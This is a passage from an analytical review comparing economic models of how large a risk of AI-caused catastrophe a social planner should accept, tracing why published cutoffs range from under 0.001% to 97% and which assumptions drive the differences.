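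### When fast growth and danger come together

If the benefits are also uncertain, the planner needs to know whether the risk is higher in the worlds where AI pays off most. Take logarithmic utility, an average risk of 20%, and growth with AI that is equally likely to be 2.5% or 10%. Welfare without AI is 350. If no catastrophe happens, welfare with AI is 362.5 in the slow case and 550 in the fast one. The result depends on where the risk lies:

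| Risk with slow growth | Risk with fast growth | Expected welfare with AI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 365 | Build |
| 40% | 0% | 384 | Build |
| 0% | 40% | 346 | Forgo |

Nothing differs between the rows except the pairing. When all the danger comes with fast growth, a catastrophe destroys the most valuable future, and average growth and average risk overstate what the planner can expect. The general formula subtracts the covariance between risk and welfare:

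expected welfare = (1 − average δ) × average U − Cov(δ, U)

The top row shows another averaging error. The cutoff is 3.4% if growth is slow and 36% if it is fast, and the average of the two is 19.9%. The correct cutoff is 23%, which comes from averaging welfare first. A planner who used 19.9% would refuse a risk of 20%, although building is better.

Experts expect both growth and catastrophe risk to be higher if AI progresses rapidly, which is some evidence that the two are correlated. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If these were extinction risks, and growth were 2.5% in the slow case and 4% in the rapid one, the covariance would lower expected welfare by only 0.75, which is trivial. Most economists can therefore ignore the correlation under their own forecasts, but it becomes important if growth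 in the rapid case is 10% or more, as many people who worry about extinction expect.

### Uncertain facts and disputed values

All these methods assume that an input has a true value the planner doesn't know. This suits φ, since evidence could in principle show whether spending can remove most of the risk. It partly suits the curvature γ, because economists can study how people trade off risk and consumption. But γ also reflects a judgement about how much a society should care about making rich people richer, which no experiment will settle.

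Jones's cutoffs for the highest acceptable risk from AI are 36%, 4.9% and 1.9% at curvatures of 1, 2 and 3, and their average is about 14%. If three committee members each held one of these cutoffs and the committee adopted the average, it would be using a cutoff that none of them holds. It would build AI at a 10% risk, even though two members consider that risk far too high and the third would accept more than three times as much.

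Averaging welfare instead of cutoffs doesn't solve the problem, because the size of a utility unit is arbitrary. At a 10% risk, building gains 145 units for someone with logarithmic utility and loses 17.5 for someone with a curvature of 2, so the sum favours building. Multiplying the second person's utility by ten would change none of that person's decisions, but the loss would become 175 and the sum would favour not building. Jones's formulas make a small percentage rise in today's consumption worth the same to both people. That is a reasonable convention, but it is still a choice about how much weight to give each person's preferences.

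Jones mostly avoids this mistake. He holds curvature and discounting fixed, and he reports the runs that value a future generation separately from the selfish ones. Counting one future generation raises mean spending from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and readers can choose between the two results on moral grounds. However, his range for the value of life does mix disputed estimates with the possible benefits of AI.

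Conclusions that hold under several sets of values are the most useful to a government whose citizens disagree. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that one such conclusion is that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of all future generations, because that could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Their cost-benefit argument could persuade people who disagree about how much future generations matter, but it still needs an estimate of how much the spending would lower the risk.

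## Why published models reach opposite recommendations

A government looking for advice that holds under several sets of values needs to know first whether the published models disagree about values at all. Some of them answer different questions. Others share a question and a formula but use different facts, or describe the danger differently. The table sets out the main models side by side:

| Model | Question | Whose welfare counts | World without the risky step | Form of the danger | Decisive assumption | Advice |
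|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, build or forgo | Use AI or give it up for good? | Everyone, including future births, discounted | 2% growth, no other dangers | One-time and immediate | Curvature, and whether AI extends lives | Build if the risk is below 4.9% (γ = 2) |
| Jones, safety spending | How much to spend on safety? | People alive now, with future generations optional | AI arrives anyway | One-time, after about ten years | How far spending lowers the risk | At least 1% of GDP a year in most cases |
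| Growiec and Prettner | Build or not, and what is safety worth? | The average person, discounted | 1.75% growth, no other dangers | Immediate, delayed or mounting | How much a year of life is worth | Build only if AI is almost completely safe, and spend far more on safety |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Does faster progress raise total risk? | A discounting planner sets policy, but survival is the test | Slower progress or stagnation | Hazard set by technology, speed and policy | Richer societies buy more safety | Regulate dangerous technologies, but don't slow progress in general |
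| Bostrom | Launch now, later or never? | People alive today | Death after 40 more years on average | One-time at launch, falling with research | Superintelligence ends ageing | Move fast, then pause briefly before deployment |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | How fast to adopt? | Society as a whole | The old technology keeps growing | A disaster at an unknown date | Some adoption is irreversible | Adopt gradually, starting where there is least to lose |
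| Gan | Can a regulator cap both risk and delay? | Not combined into one measure | An 18-month takeoff at full speed | From time and from progress | How productive safety research is | Do safety research first, then develop |

### Conflicts that vanish

Building AI soon is compatible with spending heavily on safety. In Jones's central case with a 3% risk, the median estimate of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, building AI gives expected welfare of 331.4, which is 6.4 more than going without it. If safety work then lowered the risk from 3% to 2%, welfare would rise by another 3.4, more than half the gain from building. A planner who forgoes AI for good, and expects nobody else to build it, has no reason to pay for AI safety.

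Growiec and Prettner give both kinds of advice in one paper. They recommend not building AI unless it is nearly safe, and they also recommend spending much more on safety. They make the second recommendation assuming that nobody can halt AI development, so it applies when the first has not been followed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who defend faster technological progress, also disagree less than it seems with people who want to pause AI. Their main result covers all technologies speeding up together, over centuries. They support measures to reduce risk that are well targeted and slow general progress only a little. A one-year pause in training the most advanced AI systems, while medicine and energy research continued, might meet both conditions. Gan's recommendation covers 30 months and a single technology, so it is possible to agree with both him and them.

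Their disagreement with Jones is partly over one exponent, which sets how danger varies with the speed of advances. Jones assumes that growth brings danger, and they question whether it does. But if safety policy is fixed and the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how quickly it comes, their formula reduces to the one in Jones's model of how long to run AI, so this part of the disagreement is about the exponent rather than the structure of the models. They also judge success differently. They ask whether humanity survives indefinitely, while Jones asks how much discounted welfare people can expect, and a planner can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

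### From Jones's 4.9% to Bostrom's 97%

Jones and Bostrom do disagree about whether to build, but most of the distance between them comes from three inputs. Changing these one after another in Jones's example takes its cutoff all the way to Bostrom's:

| Change to Jones's example, each added to the last | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| AI lowers the death rate to 0.07% a year, as Bostrom assumes | 50% |
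| The planner counts only people alive now and gives every year equal weight | 93% |
| The death rate without AI is 2.5% a year, not 1% | 97% |

By the bottom row, AI's effect on economic growth hardly affects the cutoff, which would still be 97% if AI brought no extra growth.

Evidence could in principle settle the first change, which concerns what superintelligence could do for medicine, but the second is a judgement about whose welfare counts and when. The effect of the second also depends on the first. If the planner stopped discounting but AI did nothing for lifespans, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 3.5%. Two people who agree about discounting can therefore draw opposite conclusions from it if they disagree about whether AI would extend lifespans.

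Bostrom and Jones also differ over how good life could become. In one version of his model, Bostrom assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. That is impossible in Jones's central case, because people today already have 6 of a possible 7 units of utility, so no amount of wealth could make life more than 17% better. By Bostrom's formula, a doubling in quality with no extra years of life would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones's planner would accept a risk of only 7.1% in exchange for infinite consumption. Whether a reader finds either figure reasonable probably depends on how much better they think life can get, and neither paper has evidence on that.

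Some value judgements could change Bostrom's advice even if only people alive today count. He points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and are less able to wait, so a planner who gives priority to the worst-off should launch earlier. But someone who thinks that a life is more or less complete at 70 should launch much later, since most of the extra centuries would then be worth little. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that very old people value staying alive, though it can't show how much anyone would value centuries of extra life.

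### Reconciling Jones with Growiec and Prettner

The gap between Jones's result and Growiec and Prettner's is harder to explain, because the planner in both papers faces the same choice and has the same utility curvature. With γ at 2 and growth with AI at 10%, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner's planner, who discounts at 3%, accepts a risk of 0.00085%, about 5,700 times less.

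Two of their inputs differ slightly from Jones's, but using them in his model widens the gap. Raising his discount rate from 2% to 3% raises his cutoff to 5.5%, and then lowering growth without AI from 2% to 1.75% raises it further, to 5.9%. The difference in utility functions must therefore account for slightly more than the whole gap.

Growiec and Prettner write utility as

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

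which at γ = 2 is 1 − 1/C. Here C is consumption divided by the minimum a person needs to survive, so utility is zero at subsistence. Unlike Jones, they don't add a constant fitted to the value of life. The value of a life-year depends entirely on how far above subsistence people start. They start from "today's consumption level" and give no number for it.

The number can be recovered from their results. At these growth and discount rates, their formula makes the cutoff almost exactly 0.40 divided by starting consumption:

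- 0.03 × (1/0.0475 − 1/0.13) = 0.40
- 0.40/0.0000085 = about 47,000

The same starting point reproduces Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs for γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, so it isn't the result of one misprinted entry. It implies that people today consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. Jones uses $40,000 and $56,000 for yearly US consumption per person, and 47,000 falls between them. Perhaps Growiec and Prettner entered consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

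With γ at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. Someone with these preferences would turn down a permanent 1% rise in consumption if it came with a one-in-four-million chance of immediate death. An ordinary American job carries a yearly risk of death more than a hundred times as large.

The starting point matters much less at low curvature. This table keeps their 10% growth and 3% discount rate and changes only the value of a life-year:

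| Curvature (γ) | Value of a life-year in their model | Their cutoff | Cutoff if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 20% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.18% | 11% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.00085% | 5.9% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Raising the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk in their model by a factor of about 23,000. With the value of a life-year held at 6, the same change cuts it by a factor of 5. Most of the sensitivity therefore comes from the value of life, which rises automatically with γ in their model.

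In their preferred case, with γ at 1.5 and growth of 30%, setting the value of a life-year at 6 raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. (One passage in the April 2026 version misprints the lower cutoff as 0.0028%, but their table lists it as 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and their later discussion also gives it correctly.) With a 16% cutoff, the planner would build AI at the AI researchers' median risk of 5% but not at the researchers' mean of 16.2%, which is just above the cutoff.

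The problem comes from the starting level of consumption, not the formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same formula but choose the starting level so that a life-year today is worth about 4 years of consumption, which in their simulation puts current consumption at about 9 times the level at which life stops being worth living. Growiec and Prettner could get Jones's value of 6 by starting at 7 times that level when γ is 2, or 16 times when γ is 1.5.

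Someone could still defend the tiny cutoffs by arguing that extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves. To bring 5.9% down to 0.00085%, extinction would have to be about 7,000 times as bad as the loss the model already counts. Growiec and Prettner mention evolutionary reasons to fear a danger to everyone more than an equal danger to each person separately, but they add any such extra fear to the discount rate, which barely changes their cutoff at γ = 2. They don't argue for a multiple in the thousands, and few people who want AI development to stop would need one that large to support their position.

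Their advice on safety spending holds up much better after the correction, because they calculate it only for logarithmic utility, where their life-year is worth a believable 11. With a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years, their planner would pay at least 12% of consumption every year to remove both risks, across the growth and discount rates they try. If a life-year were worth 6, that minimum would be 7.5%. This check supports their claim that the finding of underinvestment is robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but no such check supports their advice against building.

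### Which assumptions move the answer most

The next table changes Jones's example one assumption at a time, first in the direction that favours building and then in the direction that favours forgoing AI. Where only one direction has been worked out, the other column has the original 4.9%. The final column divides the higher cutoff by the lower one:

| Assumption | Kind of disagreement | Favours building | Favours forgoing | Ratio |
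|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on another danger of 0.1% a year | Fact | Removes it: 9.6% | Doubles it: 0.3% | About 30 |
| Curvature (γ) | Fact and value | 1: 36% | 3: 1.9% | 19 |
| Badness of extinction beyond the deaths involved | Value | No worse: 4.9% | Ten times as bad: 0.5% | 10 |
| AI's effect on death rates | Fact | Halves them: 29% | None: 4.9% | 6 |
| Growth with AI | Fact | 30%: 6.3% | 3%: 1.5% | 4 |
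| Using only part of the technology | Structure | Possible: 15% | Impossible: 4.9% | 3 |
| What happens if the planner refuses | Structure | A rival builds at a 10% risk: 10% | Society builds in ten years at a 2% risk: 3.3% | 3 |
| Value of a life-year | Fact and value | 3: 8.7% | 11: 2.8% | 3 |
| When extinction would come | Structure | After 50 years: 12.9% | At once: 4.9% | 3 |
| Growth without AI | Fact | 1.25%: 6.6% | 3%: 3.4% | 2 |
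| When faster growth starts | Fact | At once: 4.9% | In ten years: 3.3% | 1.5 |

This ranking depends on the ranges, which other people could reasonably set differently. If the range for the value of a life-year went up to the 47,000 in Growiec and Prettner's model, that row would move from the lower half of the table to the top by a very wide margin. If the growth row extended down to Acemoglu's estimate of the gains from AI as an ordinary tool, which justifies a risk of only 0.03%, growth would rank first among the remaining rows. The value of a life-year and growth without AI rank low partly because economists have enough data on them to keep the ranges narrow. A high rank can mean that an input is important, that people know little about it, or both.

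The ranking also depends on the measure. Using percentage points instead of ratios puts curvature first, death rates second, and AI's effect on other dangers only fourth.

A planner may care more about whether an assumption changes the decision, which depends on the risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the planner builds AI in every case in the table except the one where it doubles another danger. At the AI researchers' mean of 16.2%, the planner refuses in all but two cases, logarithmic utility and halved death rates. At their median of 5%, every row has at least one case where the planner refuses, and most also have one where the planner builds. The whole table therefore matters to people who think the risk is around 5%, while people confident that it is much higher or lower can ignore most of it.

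Two reasonable people can disagree more than any single row suggests, because they may differ on several rows at once. Someone who expects AI to extend lives usually expects it to bring fast growth too, while someone who expects neither may also think that extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

### Whether models this fragile are any use for policy

Published cutoffs range from less than 0.001% to more than 97%. Critics can reasonably say that a method this flexible gives no guidance, because an official can choose the answer first and then find assumptions to match. A precise number also looks more authoritative than the guesses behind it.

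Häggström writes that the thought of Bostrom's timing paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. In 2016 he was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might treat an earlier claim of Bostrom's as a guide to policy. That claim was that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Taken literally, it would justify almost any sacrifice for safety. The new paper counts only people alive today and often favours accepting high risks. Bostrom's earlier calculation therefore supports extreme caution and his new ones often support considerable haste, mainly because they count different people's lives.

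Mistakes are another problem, because nobody can check a cutoff against an observed outcome. Houlden announced the error in his results on pauses 16 months after publishing them. Growiec and Prettner thank Jones, Trammell and two anonymous reviewers for their comments, but their paper still gives no number for the starting consumption level that determines its answer.

Most of the authors agree that nobody should read a policy straight off their results, but this disclaimer protects them more than their readers, who tend to remember the number. Jones's model began as a rough calculation done out of curiosity, and the results surprised him, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute that interviewed him. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself imply particular policies, because nobody fully controls the timing of AI and a badly designed pause could make things worse.

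The best argument for the models is that they show which disagreements matter. Without equations, Jones's caution and Growiec and Prettner's near-total refusal would look like a difference in temperament or in attitudes to risk. Because both papers state their formulas, anyone can trace the gap to a single input, the value of a year of life, and ask whether it is 6 years of consumption or 47,000. The steps from Jones to Bostrom similarly show that the two could usefully argue about ageing but not about economic growth. Officials who refuse to use a model still have to weigh growth against danger, but their assumptions are much harder to find.

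This defence is limited because a model can rank only the disagreements it contains, and these models leave out consent, political freedom and most of the question of who gains and who loses. They also assume that a planner decides for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect the real decision to fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. The planner's cutoff may have little influence on them, even if an economist calculates it carefully.

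Some newer models require less precise inputs and may be more useful for it. Gan looks for rules under which a regulator keeps its promises at every level of safety productivity it can't rule out. He reports that Koh and Sanguanmoo found something similar for speed limits on technology, where a limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about the dangers. Such results don't require one correct value for the unknown input, but they do require a bound on how bad it could be, and nobody has measured that for safety research either.

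The critics are right that no government should adopt 4.9%, or any other cutoff in these papers, as a legal limit on risk. But officials can still use the models to test arguments. If a company says that faster growth alone justifies a 10% chance of extinction, officials can ask what curvature it assumes, since even infinite consumption wouldn't justify that risk at a curvature of 2. They can also ask a campaigner who says that no benefit could justify a 1% risk whether that would still be true if AI doubled everyone's lifespan.
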